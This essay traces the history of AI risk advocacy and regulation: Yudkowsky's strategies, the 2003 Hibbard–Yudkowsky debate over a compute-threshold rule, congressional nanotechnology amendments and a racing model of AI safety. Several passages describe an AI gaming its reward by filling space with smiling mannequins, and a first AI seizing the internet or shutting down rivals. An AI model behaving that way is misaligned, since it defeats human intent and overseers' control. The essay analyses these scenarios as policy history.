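Yudkowsky preferred a strategy that people could begin without permission. Campaigners for a law or a ban achieve nothing until they have enough political power to pass it, whereas each person who helps speed up a favoured technology can do a little good straight away.

The institute followed this advice. It started its own Friendly AI project, tried to persuade other projects to adopt its ideas, and circulated the theory as widely as it could.

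Selective support has no political threshold, but it does have a technical one, which may be higher. If the first superintelligence decides everything, a Friendly AI project that finishes second achieves nothing, however good its theory, unless the winner has used that theory.

The strategy also assumes that people can speed up safe AI without speeding up AI in general. In the comments on *The problem of graceful deference*, Wei Dai's list of mistakes includes aiming for a technological victory without worrying enough that others would be inspired to do the same. It also includes believing that a small team could win the race despite the extra work of making its AI safe. Another commenter thinks one of the main effects of Yudkowsky's work was to draw young people into AI. Nobody knows how fast the field would have moved without the institute. The institute did not build the Friendly AI that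 the strategy required, and the companies that took the lead were far larger.

### Everyone, most people or a few

Yudkowsky made the argument more general in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In the later part of the chapter, which MIRI has also published in Korean as *전세계적 위험에 인공지능이 미칠 수 있는 긍정적•부정적 영향*, he sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. The right one for AI depends on what the first powerful AIs could do:

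| Strategy | Who must cooperate | When it would suit AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unanimous | Everyone, since one small group can ruin it | One AI could destroy humanity despite the efforts of Friendly AIs, and no AI could stop people from building more |
| Majority | Most of a legislature, an electorate or the UN's member states | The first AI can't cause a global catastrophe alone, and many Friendly AIs can protect people from a few unFriendly ones |
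| Easy local | One group with enough will, talent and money | The first AI can't cause a global catastrophe alone, and one Friendly AI, working with human institutions, can hold off any number of unFriendly ones |
| Hard local | One group, which must succeed at the first attempt | The first AI past some threshold can destroy humanity if it is unFriendly, and can prevent this if it is Friendly |

Yudkowsky considered unanimous strategies unworkable, although people kept proposing them. Majority strategies sometimes work, but they take decades, and he warned against attempting one without being willing to spend a lifetime on it. They look more promising in history books than they are, because the books leave out most of the failures. He thought a local strategy was usually more plausible. Raising a hundred million dollars isn't easy, he wrote, but it is much easier than pushing through a global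 political change.

The three policies of 2001 fit this scheme. Speeding up a good technology is a local strategy, slowing a dangerous one needs a majority, and stopping one tends to need everybody.

The comparison with a hundred million dollars is probably true, but it leaves out most of what a group could ask for. A national law or a new government office is a much smaller request than a global political change. Open Philanthropy later launched a policy research centre, CSET, for little more than fifty million dollars. A hundred million dollars was also a large sum for the advocates, enough to cover two centuries of work at the Singularity Institute's 2011 rate of spending. It still would not have been enough to win, because the leading AI companies went on to spend many times as much.

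A technology that anyone can build can be stopped only if everyone cooperates, but if it takes a huge data centre, the countries with the chips and electricity may be able to stop it among themselves. In 2008, Yudkowsky could imagine rules that controlled a few extremely expensive computers, but he thought the raw materials for AI were already everywhere, including in people's watches and dishwashers. Dangerous AI was a matter "only" of "missing knowledge", not of large installations like the centrifuges that enrich uranium. He expected the whole AI community to fight limits on the use of supercomputers in AI research, and he would not argue for them. But he wouldn't make much effort to oppose them either, because he didn't expect a Friendly AI project to need supercomputers.

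He predicted that better hardware would let people build AI by combining techniques they poorly understood, which is roughly what happened. But they needed a great deal of hardware to do it, so the large installations mattered after all.

Unlike *Creating Friendly AI*, the chapter describes a law that might help in the majority case. Legislation could require researchers to report their Friendliness strategies publicly, or penalise those whose AIs caused damage. It wouldn't prevent every mistake, but it might be enough if most AIs turned out Friendly. The reporting rule is as specific as a policy request, and California's 2025 law resembles it. But Yudkowsky wasn't asking any legislature to pass it; he used it as an illustration in an argument for abstaining.

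The example also changes Yudkowsky's 2001 argument that a law was worth having only if it guaranteed a Friendly AI. In the majority case, a law that improves most AIs is good enough, because people and Friendly AIs can deal with the rest. Yudkowsky was therefore objecting to relying on imperfect laws where people could not recover from the first mistake.

### What depends on a hard takeoff

Yudkowsky believed that people lived in such a world, and planned for the hard local case. He thought a sharp jump in intelligence was the most likely outcome, and used an example from physics to explain how it could happen. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built a nuclear reactor by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. The reaction depended on *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. The team added material slowly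 until *k* reached 1.0006, and the reaction then sustained itself and grew. There were about 1,200 generations of neutrons every two minutes, and 1.0006^1200 is about 2, so the reaction's intensity doubled every two minutes.

An AI that improves itself might have a similar threshold. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 more, progress fades unless programmers keep contributing. At 1.0006, it accelerates on its own. Years of slow, steady research could therefore end in a sudden jump, and legislators watching the pace of research would get no warning. Fermi had calculated in advance which layer would make the reactor critical, but nobody had a comparable calculation for AI. The example therefore shows that a jump is possible, but not that it is likely.

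The economist Robin Hanson, a research associate at FHI, was the best-known critic of this premise among people who took the subject seriously. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a collection of his exchanges with Yudkowsky, he expected many projects to advance by borrowing from one another, so that no single project would suddenly overtake the rest of the world.

Bayesian Investor found some of Yudkowsky's claims about speed implausible but thought they mattered little. The argument needs only an important first-mover advantage, which the reviewer thought depended only weakly on how fast an AI improves. That judgment seems too generous. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI solves a key problem in biology three days before its rival and invents nanotechnology six hours before the rival does. It can then shut the rival down, because the last step takes less time than the lead.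 If the last step took three years, a three-day lead would be worth almost nothing. Yudkowsky also described another route to a first-mover advantage that depends less on speed, in which the first AI takes over a unique resource such as the internet.

Even a slow takeoff with a first-mover advantage would be different for governments, because they would have time to see the leader coming. The conclusions of 2001 and 2008 don't all suffer equally:

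| Conclusion | If the takeoff takes years |
| --- | --- |
| Lawmakers will choose bad rules | Still possible, but they can correct the rules after smaller accidents |
| No checkable law can guarantee safety | Still true of laws on design, but a law can help without a guarantee |
| The best researchers will get safety right | Unaffected, since it depends on their ability and motives |
| Politics will corrupt the theory | Unaffected |
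| A ban gives the lead to those who ignore it | Still a cost, but other countries have time to find them and respond |
| One careful team is enough | Fails, unless a first-mover advantage survives or one Friendly AI can hold off the others |

Since the early 2020s, AI has improved in public, and governments have had time to pass some laws. This doesn't refute the idea of a hard takeoff, which is a claim about what happens once AI can improve itself without people.

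Yudkowsky had a reason to prepare for a sudden jump in AI capability even if he might be wrong about one coming. An AI that stays Friendly through a jump should also stay Friendly without one, and if no jump came, he thought it should be possible to switch to making most AIs Friendly. This reasoning works for engineering but less well for politics, because by his own account a majority strategy takes decades to build, and technical research doesn't build it. MIRI moved policy and communications ahead of technical alignment research in 2024, twenty-three years after *Creating Friendly AI*, so it began this slow work when it believed there was little time left.

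## The 2003 challenge to name one enforceable regulation

In May 2003, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, drafted a regulation after Yudkowsky challenged him to name a single rule that a government could enforce. The draft included a threshold of computing power, an idea that lawmakers took up twenty years later. It is the strongest evidence against the claim that AI risk advocates asked governments for nothing before 2015.

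The two men argued on SL4, a mailing list for people interested in the singularity, which Hibbard described as a time when intelligence increases very quickly to very high levels. Most of the messages have the subject line *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (SIAI was the Singularity Institute). Hibbard kept a selection of the messages on his website and shortened some of his opponents' messages, so the extracts may show his opponents at their least careful.

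### Greed or accident

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) attacked the institute's 2001 case against regulation, which relied on the best researchers to make AI safe. He thought the most powerful AIs would run on "$5,000,000,000 computers owned by wealthy organizations", and that those organisations, rather than the researchers, would choose the AIs' goals. Companies would choose profit, and governments political and military power. In his view, only a strong public movement could force them to protect everyone else, by pressing elected governments to regulate AI and set up an agency to monitor its development.

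Yudkowsky (2003) replied the next day that he was worried about accidents. Few people want to destroy the world, but someone with enough computing power might produce an AI by brute force without understanding it. He saw no conflict of interest for politics to settle, because anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could also give it values that were fair to the whole species. People who wanted an AI merely for profit or power would lack the understanding to control it, and would die with everyone else.

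This reply assumes that people who understand AI deeply will also be generous with it. That seems too hopeful, since experts have often used their skills for a company or an army. But Hibbard's fear also assumes that a greedy organisation can control its AI, since otherwise it wouldn't benefit, and if control is very hard, Yudkowsky's accident happens first.

Yudkowsky then listed six assumptions about AI that he thought Hibbard's politics required, and rejected all of them. Hibbard's answer of 11 May 2003 took them one at a time:

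| Assumption, according to Yudkowsky | Hibbard's answer |
| --- | --- |
| AIs are tools that amplify their users' short-term goals | He never said "short-term"; intelligence involves understanding long-term effects |
| An AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory | Power also depends on efficient algorithms, but powerful organisations will get hold of those |
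| There is no hard takeoff and no "first" AI | "Where did this come from?" |
| Anyone can make an AI that does anything, and AI morality is easy | He never said that building safe AI was easy |
| Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe | People expect this of nuclear regulators, and nobody said it would be simple |
| Officials can understand the choices that matter, and controlling them is worth more than the developers' greater competence | An AI built for profit may empower its owners at everyone else's expense, and one built for military victory may kill many people |

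Hibbard disowned most of the list, but he and Yudkowsky did disagree about the last two items. Yudkowsky objected to regulation only as a defence against AI that goes through a hard takeoff. If a program could not rapidly improve itself, and officials could understand what was at stake, he might treat it as "ordinary politics".

In the same message he admitted that he could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers understood enough to have written the guidelines themselves.

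### Goertzel's diagnosis

On 23 May the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested that the list was divided mainly over takeoff speed. Only people who expected a soft takeoff, with AI arriving gradually, could hope for government regulation and careful peer review. Much of what the institute said applied instead to a hard takeoff. Goertzel expected something in between, which he did not find very reassuring.

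Hibbard largely accepted this in his reply of 26 May 2003. He thought the first intelligent machines might be decades away, because nobody was making progress on connecting words to experience. He gave the example that a machine can't reason well about horses if it doesn't connect the word "horse" to the sight, sound or smell of one. He expected years or decades more to pass between the first intelligent machines and the singularity, since even a very intelligent machine would need a lot of experience to learn good judgement. He conceded that if the singularity came too quickly for the public to react, there was no point worrying about regulation.

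Language models have since learned to reason about horses mostly from text, so his argument for a long wait has not held up well. The time between the first capable machines and any singularity matters more for regulation, and several years of it have already passed.

The quarrel was about more than takeoff speed. Two people who both expected a ten-year takeoff could still disagree about whether Congress would use that time well and which goals were safe to give a machine.

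Others on the list objected that regulation would slow honest projects and let outlaws win. Hibbard replied that outlaws would have to hide their computers, staff and network use, while a government could spend on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He called the problem of countries without regulation "disturbing" and could only hope that democracies would cooperate and develop AI first. Like Yudkowsky, he considered a complete ban on AI technically impossible.

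### The draft

Yudkowsky issued his challenge the same day. He asked for "one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable", that would improve the chances of a safe singularity if a government tried to enforce it. He said no proponent of AI regulation had yet met the challenge. In 2001 he had dismissed laws because none could guarantee a Friendly AI. The new standard was fairer, since Hibbard had to show only that a law would help.

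Hibbard began his draft of 29 May 2003 by saying that he had no experience of politics, law or security and that professionals would need to refine his ideas. Under his one-sentence rule, if a machine can learn and runs at *N* operations per second or more, its initial training may reward only "human happiness".

He defined both important terms. A system learns if its responses to inputs change over time. Experts in human behaviour would measure happiness by training a program to recognise it in faces, voices and body language, and the program's output would serve as the reward.

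He guessed from expert opinions that *N* might be 10^15. He wanted it high enough to leave ordinary computing alone and low enough to exclude intelligence significantly greater than human. Most weather models would be exempt at any speed because they don't learn. Owners of harmless learning systems above the limit could apply for individual exemptions, and inspections would verify how they used the systems. Courts would settle disputes with the help of expert witnesses.

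Hibbard offered two ways to enforce the rule. In the strict version, only a government project could build learning machines above the threshold. The project could employ people from private companies and develop several competing designs, and its resources would draw talented designers away from illegal projects. In the looser version, the government would also license outside projects and place inspectors in their design teams. The designers would have to convince the inspectors that they complied. In both versions, the National Academies of Engineering and Science would oversee reviews of every design.

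He suggested catching illegal projects through their hardware, because chips are everywhere but few factories make them. Manufacturers could build a control into every chip faster than *N*/*M*, with *M* at 1,000 or 10,000. The control would detect when enough chips had been joined to work on a single large problem, and would shut them down unless they had an inspection certificate. He borrowed the idea from an industry plan he opposed, which would have put copyright protection into chips. Governments could also ban open sales of chips above *N*/*M* and reserve them for inspected data centres. Police could recruit informers, because a project that size is hard to keep secret and its members would quarrel.

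Treaties would prohibit military use of learning machines above the threshold. International bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency would coordinate regulation and inspection.

Hibbard listed events that might wreck the plan. A new technology such as quantum computing might let anyone with $100 million build a machine that performed 10^30 operations per second. An AI project might reach human-level intelligence with only 10^11 operations per second, one ten-thousandth of his limit. Saddam Hussein might buy a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hire some brilliant designers.

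### Happiness without people

Yudkowsky objected to the required goal, in a passage Hibbard quoted in his reply of 30 May 2003. A machine whose goal was to see happy faces could drug everyone, or fill space with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" that had the right expressions. The rule would seem to work for as long as the machine was too weak to replace people or calculated that it would lose a fight against them, so inspectors would see nothing wrong until it was too late.

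Hibbard replied that a machine that confused a mannequin with a happy person would not be intelligent. He argued that an intelligent one would learn that people are happy when they have families, food, freedom and meaningful work, and would plan for their long-term happiness. He said he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

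Yudkowsky's argument is stronger. His machine may know that mannequins feel nothing, but its training rewarded it for whatever the recogniser counts as happiness, and the recogniser counts mannequins as happy. Hibbard's example doesn't answer this, because he cared about his wife as well as the sound of her voice, and the draft doesn't explain how a machine would come to do the same. Developers now often train AI systems against a second model that predicts human approval, similar to Hibbard's recogniser, and regularly find systems scoring well in unintended ways.

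However, the objection does not affect most of the draft. If lawmakers deleted the required goal, they would still have a threshold, a licensing system, inspectors and controls on chips. They could use these to enforce a different safety rule or to stop unlicensed projects. Yudkowsky had asked for a rule that was both enforceable and helpful, and his reply about mannequins disputed only whether the proposed rule would help.

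He wrote that if he were given to trying to pass regulations, "which I'm not", he would prohibit Hibbard's reinforcement architecture because it was invariably fatal. Hibbard answered that the ban would ensure safety by eliminating intelligence.

### Trust in Congress

Yudkowsky thought the draft was also evidence against lawmakers. He wrote that democracy has known bugs, and that Hibbard had just demonstrated one that would kill people. He considered Congress dangerous because it "is not capable of understanding how little it knows". In his message of 29 May 2003, he added that people who felt entitled because voters supported them would lack the humility to survive the singularity.

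Yudkowsky had a point about overconfidence, since Hibbard's central rule sounded humane and might have been disastrous. But Hibbard's bad first draft is weak evidence that Congress would have passed a bad law. Congress normally hears from critics before it passes a bill, and Yudkowsky, who found the flaw within a day, could have pointed it out at a hearing.

Samantha (2003), another member of the list, shared Yudkowsky's distrust, writing that most Americans believed in demons and could not find Iraq on a map, so they did not deserve Hibbard's faith. Hibbard thanked Yudkowsky for his honesty and said that people would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the institute. He later compared the institute's attitude to that of Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s, who also claimed to serve humanity while despising ordinary people.

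### From operations per second to total operations

Hibbard's threshold of 10^15 operations per second would have affected nobody in 2003. It was 25 times the speed of a large computing facility he mentioned, which ran at 4 × 10^13, and no supercomputer reached it until IBM's Roadrunner in 2008. The high threshold fits his view that regulating the research of 2003 would be counter-productive.

Hibbard's rule would now cover a single chip. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision that developers commonly use for training. Every small company or university group that trained a model on an H100 would need an exemption, a licence or a place in the government project.

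The limit on sales would be even harder to accept. With *M* at 1,000, *N*/*M* is 10^12 operations per second. Hibbard thought that chips would stop improving at about that speed, and that it was plenty for graphics and sound. A PlayStation 5 performs about 10^13 operations per second, so shops could not sell it.

The laws of the 2020s count something else, the total number of operations that a developer uses to train a model:

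| Rule | What it counts | Threshold | Time for one chip at 10^15 per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hibbard's draft, 2003 | Operations per second | 10^15 | Over the limit at once |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Total training operations | 10^25 | About 320 years |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Total training operations | 10^26 | About 3,200 years |

The last figure comes from dividing 10^26 by 10^15, which gives 10^11 seconds. A year has about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds, so the chip would need roughly 3,170 years. A company with 100,000 such chips could do the same work in 10^6 seconds, or less than twelve days. In practice it might take a month, because chips rarely run at full speed during training.

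The change of unit therefore exempts almost everyone who owns a fast computer and applies only to the few organisations that can afford an enormous training run. It also removes an easy way around the rule, since a developer who uses slower machines for longer reaches the same total.

But a total is harder to check. An inspector can work out a machine's speed from its hardware before anyone switches it on, whereas regulators usually depend on a developer's own records to learn how many operations a training run took. A training total also puts no limit on how many copies of a finished model its owner may run, or how fast. (Hibbard's draft has a related gap. By his definition, a finished model whose responses no longer change has stopped learning, so the rule might not cover it.)

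Regulators have still sometimes used computing speed as a criterion. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on large training runs and on computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. That speed is 100,000 times the number Hibbard gave in the same unit.

Both units lose accuracy when researchers find better algorithms, as Hibbard recognised with his example of human-level intelligence at 10^11. His limit now looks far too low, because a single H100 does not produce anything like superhuman intelligence with current methods. It could look sensible again if somebody discovers far more efficient methods.

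### A congressman who was already interested

While Yudkowsky was explaining why Congress could not be trusted with the subject, Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, was trying to raise it there. Sherman sat on the House Committee on Science, which was considering a bill to fund nanotechnology. On 9 April 2003 the committee held a hearing, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003). The four witnesses included the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, but nobody from the Singularity Institute. Sherman asked them how long it would take for AI to surpass human intelligence, and their answers ranged from 25 to 45 years.

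*Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), the committee's report on the bill, describes several amendments that Sherman offered on 1 May. The committee agreed that research on ethical concerns should include the possible development of "non-human intelligence". It also accepted a study of safety standards, whose topics included the use of nanotechnology to develop AI. It rejected a proposal by Sherman and Chris Bell to reserve 5% of the money for research on social and ethical implications. The bill authorised about $2.36 billion over three years, so 5% would have been about $118 million. Most of that would probably have gone to subjects such as the toxicity of small particles, but $118 million was thousands of times larger than the Singularity Institute's bank balance.

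Sherman argued for the money by comparing nanotechnology to nuclear weapons, as The Hill's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003) reported. Einstein had warned President Roosevelt about the bomb in 1939, six years before the United States used it. Sherman said that this time "the Einsteins out there" owed the public more notice than that.

The House passed the bill by 405 votes to 19 on 7 May, according to the National Institutes of Health's summary, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*. Hibbard posted his critique two days later. In December a version became law as the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*. It required the national nanotechnology programme to consider ethical, legal and environmental concerns, including the possible use of nanotechnology in "developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". It also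 ordered the National Research Council to carry out a one-time study of responsible development that covered AI among other topics.

These clauses cover AI only as a product of nanotechnology, and they don't restrict anyone who builds it. But they specify who must do what, and the act also requires an annual report on how much the programme spends on such concerns. Superhuman AI was in an American statute less than three years after *Creating Friendly AI* appeared.

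Sherman stayed interested, and in *Engineered Intelligence* (2007) he called engineered intelligence "more explosive than even the spread of nuclear weapons". The speech, which he updated in 2013, contains two of the advocates' arguments: that intelligent computers would help people build more intelligent ones, in a feedback loop, and that keeping a malevolent machine in a box would fail because somebody would let it out in exchange for a good stock tip. He had also urged DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to design computers that were useful but lacked self-awareness, or at least ambition. He submitted the speech to the House science committee again in 2019.

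There is little evidence of how the advocates responded. In his critique, Hibbard mentions that members of the SL4 list had discussed testimony before Sherman's committee, and that people in the discussion resisted regulation as interference with their research. This is a single remark by an opponent, and it doesn't rule out that somebody on the list wrote to Sherman.

Peterson's testimony shows what they could have tried. She represented a small organisation with unusual ideas, and she opposed delaying nanotechnology for much the same reason that Yudkowsky opposed a ban on AI, that law-abiding countries would give up the lead to others. But she did ask Congress for one thing, a review in which unbiased physicists would judge whether products could be built molecule by molecule. Three weeks later the committee added a feasibility study to the bill, though other people may have asked for it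 too. The final act changed the study's subject to molecular self-assembly, so her side did not get quite what it wanted.

### One man's proposal

Hibbard's draft passes the three-part test for a concrete request. It names who must act (anyone building a fast learning machine, with the government as enforcer) and what they must do, and inspectors can check compliance by measuring a machine's speed and examining what its training rewards. These checks could show whether the builder had obeyed the rule, though not whether the machine would treat people well. Unlike the nanotechnology act, the draft would also have constrained developers. On paper, the first concrete proposal came twelve years before 2015.

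Hibbard's proposal was a post on a mailing list, not a request to a government. He wrote it to answer a challenge, called it his "initial crack", and did not want anyone to regulate the research of the day. He hoped a public movement would later demand something like it, but no such movement existed.

The draft did not represent the other advocates either. By Hibbard's account, the institute and most members of SL4 wanted AI without regulation. The arms controllers whom Adler studied disagreed about their final goal but supported the same next step. Hibbard and Yudkowsky both thought that badly designed AI could be catastrophic, but they disagreed about what made it dangerous, which goals were safe and whom to trust. Yudkowsky thought the draft's central rule would kill everyone, so he could hardly have supported it as a compromise.

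Hibbard (2005) tried again in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, complaining that the institute was still advising people to ignore politics. He doubted that it could beat Google, IBM or the Pentagon to AI, and expected the American government to seize the project if it did. As a precedent, he cited George Davida, a professor whose encryption work the government tried to suppress after he filed a patent application in 1977. The precedent is mixed, since Hibbard acknowledged that the government later more or less gave up suppressing such research.

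In May 2006 he sent in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2006). He asked whether the institute intended to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react. If not, he wanted to know how it would get others to use its design without government action. The "hard local" strategy in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter depends on a single group, which is close to a yes to the first part.

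## Studying governments without asking anything of them

Governance research, the study of how institutions could handle advanced AI, can address policy questions without advocating a policy. A researcher may explain what would happen if two countries raced to build AI, or which kinds of treaty an inspector could verify, and leave the decision to others.

Studying governments is hard to separate cleanly from advocacy, because a researcher who shows that one policy works better than another has come close to recommending it. A later survey of the field, *Advanced AI governance*, treats problems, options and proposals separately, and starts with work that only clarifies the problem. A practical test is whether a paper contains a request that a government could refuse. Most of what AI risk advocates wrote about states between 2002 and 2018 contained no such request.

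### Before the field had a name

In 2002, a year before Hibbard drafted his regulation, Bostrom's *Existential Risks* ended a survey of possible catastrophes with "tentative recommendations" for policy. He wanted more research, since scholars had written more about the dung fly than about existential risks. He also wanted a framework through which countries could share the cost of reducing such risks, because national laws would achieve little if a less scrupulous country went ahead.

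Bostrom's harshest proposal concerned nanotechnology. If a laboratory built a machine that could assemble almost anything atom by atom, and destructive self-replicating devices proved easier to make than defences against them, he thought responsible countries should regulate the machine, monitor its use and press others to join them. As a last resort, he thought they should use force against a country that refused.

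He proposed nothing like this for AI. He thought people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, and he already wanted superintelligence early, partly because it could advise on policy. His general strategy was "differential technological development", or slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. It closely resembles Yudkowsky's selective support.

Bostrom had suggestions that a finance ministry could have acted on, including more money for tracking asteroids and a public watchdog that could commission reviews of hazardous physics experiments, but he proposed nothing for governments to do about AI. He did have a policy audience in mind. In a note in the Foresight Institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he wondered whether the paper could become a white paper for the institute.

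Seven years later, *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) took up an objection that had discouraged people from thinking about treaties. Critics of regulation said it would fail because countries would compete with one another, and they pointed to failures to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman examined how AI differs from nuclear weapons.

LessWrong's *Regulation and AI Risk*, a short guide to the debate, credits Shulman and Stuart Armstrong with the argument that AI might be so destabilising that world leaders would cooperate more than usual. It contrasts this with Mark Gubrud's 1997 argument that nanotechnology could make countries more self-reliant, and so less interested in cooperating, and that advanced AI could add to the effect. Both effects seem possible, and they could occur in the same country at different times.

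Later writers have cited Shulman's work in support of worldwide surveillance for rogue AI projects. But discussing what such a regime might achieve is very different from asking a particular government to set one up. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) returned to the subject in a text that gives Shulman's affiliation as the Singularity Institute. At least one of the institute's researchers was studying what governments might do, although its list of activities that year included no work with them.

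McGinnis (2010), a law professor, made the most definite proposal of the period in *Accelerating AI*, although he considered fears of uncontrollable machines "overblown". He did not rule out a malevolent AI, but he opposed bans and heavy regulation for reasons much like Yudkowsky's. He wrote that people can do AI research in a garage, whereas a nuclear bomb requires a large industrial base, and that no country would give up the military advantages of AI. He also rejected Bill Joy's idea that scientists should swear an oath not to work on dangerous AI, because he thought many would refuse and the rest couldn't predict which discoveries would turn out to matter.

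McGinnis wanted the American government to pay for research on friendly AI instead. He thought the government didn't know enough to write requirements for a friendly AI, or even to define the goal clearly enough to offer a prize. He therefore proposed that panels of computer and cognitive scientists choose among competing projects, as panels already did for medical research at the National Institutes of Health. The programme would start small and expand if it worked. In a footnote, he contrasted his proposal with the position of the Singularity Institute, which seemed to him to want the government not to get involved.

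McGinnis's proposal comes very close to a concrete request. It names a government and describes a programme whose existence anyone could check, though it leaves out the agency and the amount. The programme would not have restricted any developer. The proposal is also more practical than Hibbard's, because a government can pay people to find out what safe AI is without already knowing the answer.

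By the early 2010s there were enough ideas of this kind for Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy to survey them in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the things people can.) They sorted the proposals into things society could do, external constraints on an AI, and designs that would make it safe from within. Regulation was one option in the first group. They judged some ideas more promising than others, but they were writing for researchers and did not give governments a list of demands.

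Few of the proposals were specific. LessWrong's guide says several authors wanted regulation but had "been vague on the details". In 2012 Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox suggested that potentially dangerous AI research should go before boards like those that review medical and social research at universities. In 2015 Kaushal and Nolan proposed government money, perhaps on the scale of a Manhattan Project, for AI projects that met certain criteria. They worried that ordinary regulation would favor anyone who evaded it. The same year Scherer argued that regulation might work after all, because governments and large companies were doing more and more of the research.

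Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) treated the politics at greater length. Its strategic chapters discuss how quickly an AI might improve, whether one project could gain enough of a lead to dominate the world, and what would happen if several powers had advanced AI at once. Bostrom thought governments might take over a project that they saw nearing success. He also saw large benefits in collaboration, since it would reduce the pressure to race. He proposed a principle that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity, and suggested that companies could promise in advance to share any profits above some enormous level. That promise is fairly specific, but it applies only to companies. The book analyzes states in some detail but proposes very few commitments for them to make.

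### How a race makes developers careless

The clearest argument for involving governments came from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which modeled how competition affects the precautions that AI developers take. The model did not include a government. FHI published the paper as a technical report, and Shulman contributed while he was a research fellow at MIRI, according to MIRI's *New Paper*.

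In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill, *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. It chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so:

score = *c* − *s*

The team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* depends only on that team's precautions.

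The maximum *µ* determines how much skill matters. If *µ* is 10, a team that drops all its precautions gains one point, while greater skill can add up to ten. If *µ* is close to 0, the team that takes the most risk wins.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, teams don't care which of them wins, and when *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

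If two teams with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1 both start with complete safety, and neither knows its own skill or its rival's, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. The value of winning instead of losing is *s* × *e*, which is 1 at this point, so the team gains about 0.01. But it also runs an extra 0.01 risk of disaster in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, an expected loss of 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team lowers its safety.

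Its rival also cuts *s*, and both teams keep cutting. As *s* falls, winning becomes less valuable, because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. When *s* reaches 0.5, a further cut of 0.01 gains a team 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005, which is no more than the team loses by making the cut. Both teams therefore stop there, with a 50% chance of disaster.

The general result for teams that know nobody's skill is:

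*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

Enmity lowers safety because it makes losing worse. Extra teams lower safety because each team is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by taking risks. If *e* falls to 0.5 in the example, *s* rises to 1 and the danger disappears.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 1:

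| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any skill level | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

One reason information is harmful is that a team that knows it is unskilled takes risks to make up for it. With two teams and *e* = 1, a team that knows only its own skill sets its safety level at half its skill level, so a team with a skill of 0.2 has a safety level of 0.1.

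When everyone's skill is public, the danger comes from a rival that has almost as much skill as the leader. Suppose the leader has a skill of 0.8 and its rival 0.6. If the leader chose a safety level above 0.2, the rival could win by cutting its own precautions far enough. With *e* = 1 it would do so, because it gains nothing from the leader's success. The leader therefore has to cut its safety level to 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. With *e* = 0.5, the rival gains something from the leader's success, so the leader can keep a safety level of 0.4.

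Adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot, because a crowded race is less likely to have an unskilled winner. At *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 4, the chance of disaster is about 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could build trust, share discoveries or merge, and that researchers could favour approaches in which cutting corners gains little. They also mentioned agreements that would let teams move away from the equilibrium. They hoped the model might help with "planning and regulating" AI, but did not say who should regulate it.

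Yet a regulator could do a lot of good in this model. When no team knows any skill levels, all of them end up with the same level of safety, so cutting corners doesn't change anyone's chance of winning. If an inspector could hold both teams in the first example to complete safety, each would still win half the time, but the risk of disaster would fall from 50% to zero. Each team's expected value from the race would rise from 0.25 to 0.5, so even bitter rivals should want the rule. In 2001, Yudkowsky's only answer to a similar race was to hope that every project would choose to be careful.

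An inspector would have to measure *s*, but nobody knows how to do that for a real AI project. Nobody has measured *µ* or *e* either, so the percentages are only illustrations. The model also leaves out small accidents that might frighten the teams into being careful.

The result about information is hard to apply to policy. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to the safest case, because people didn't know how hard AI was or which approach would work. Companies now publish scores on the same tests and can see who is ahead, which is closer to the case where everyone's skill is public. But secrecy would make it harder for companies to trust one another and reach agreements, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote.

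### A political scientist takes over

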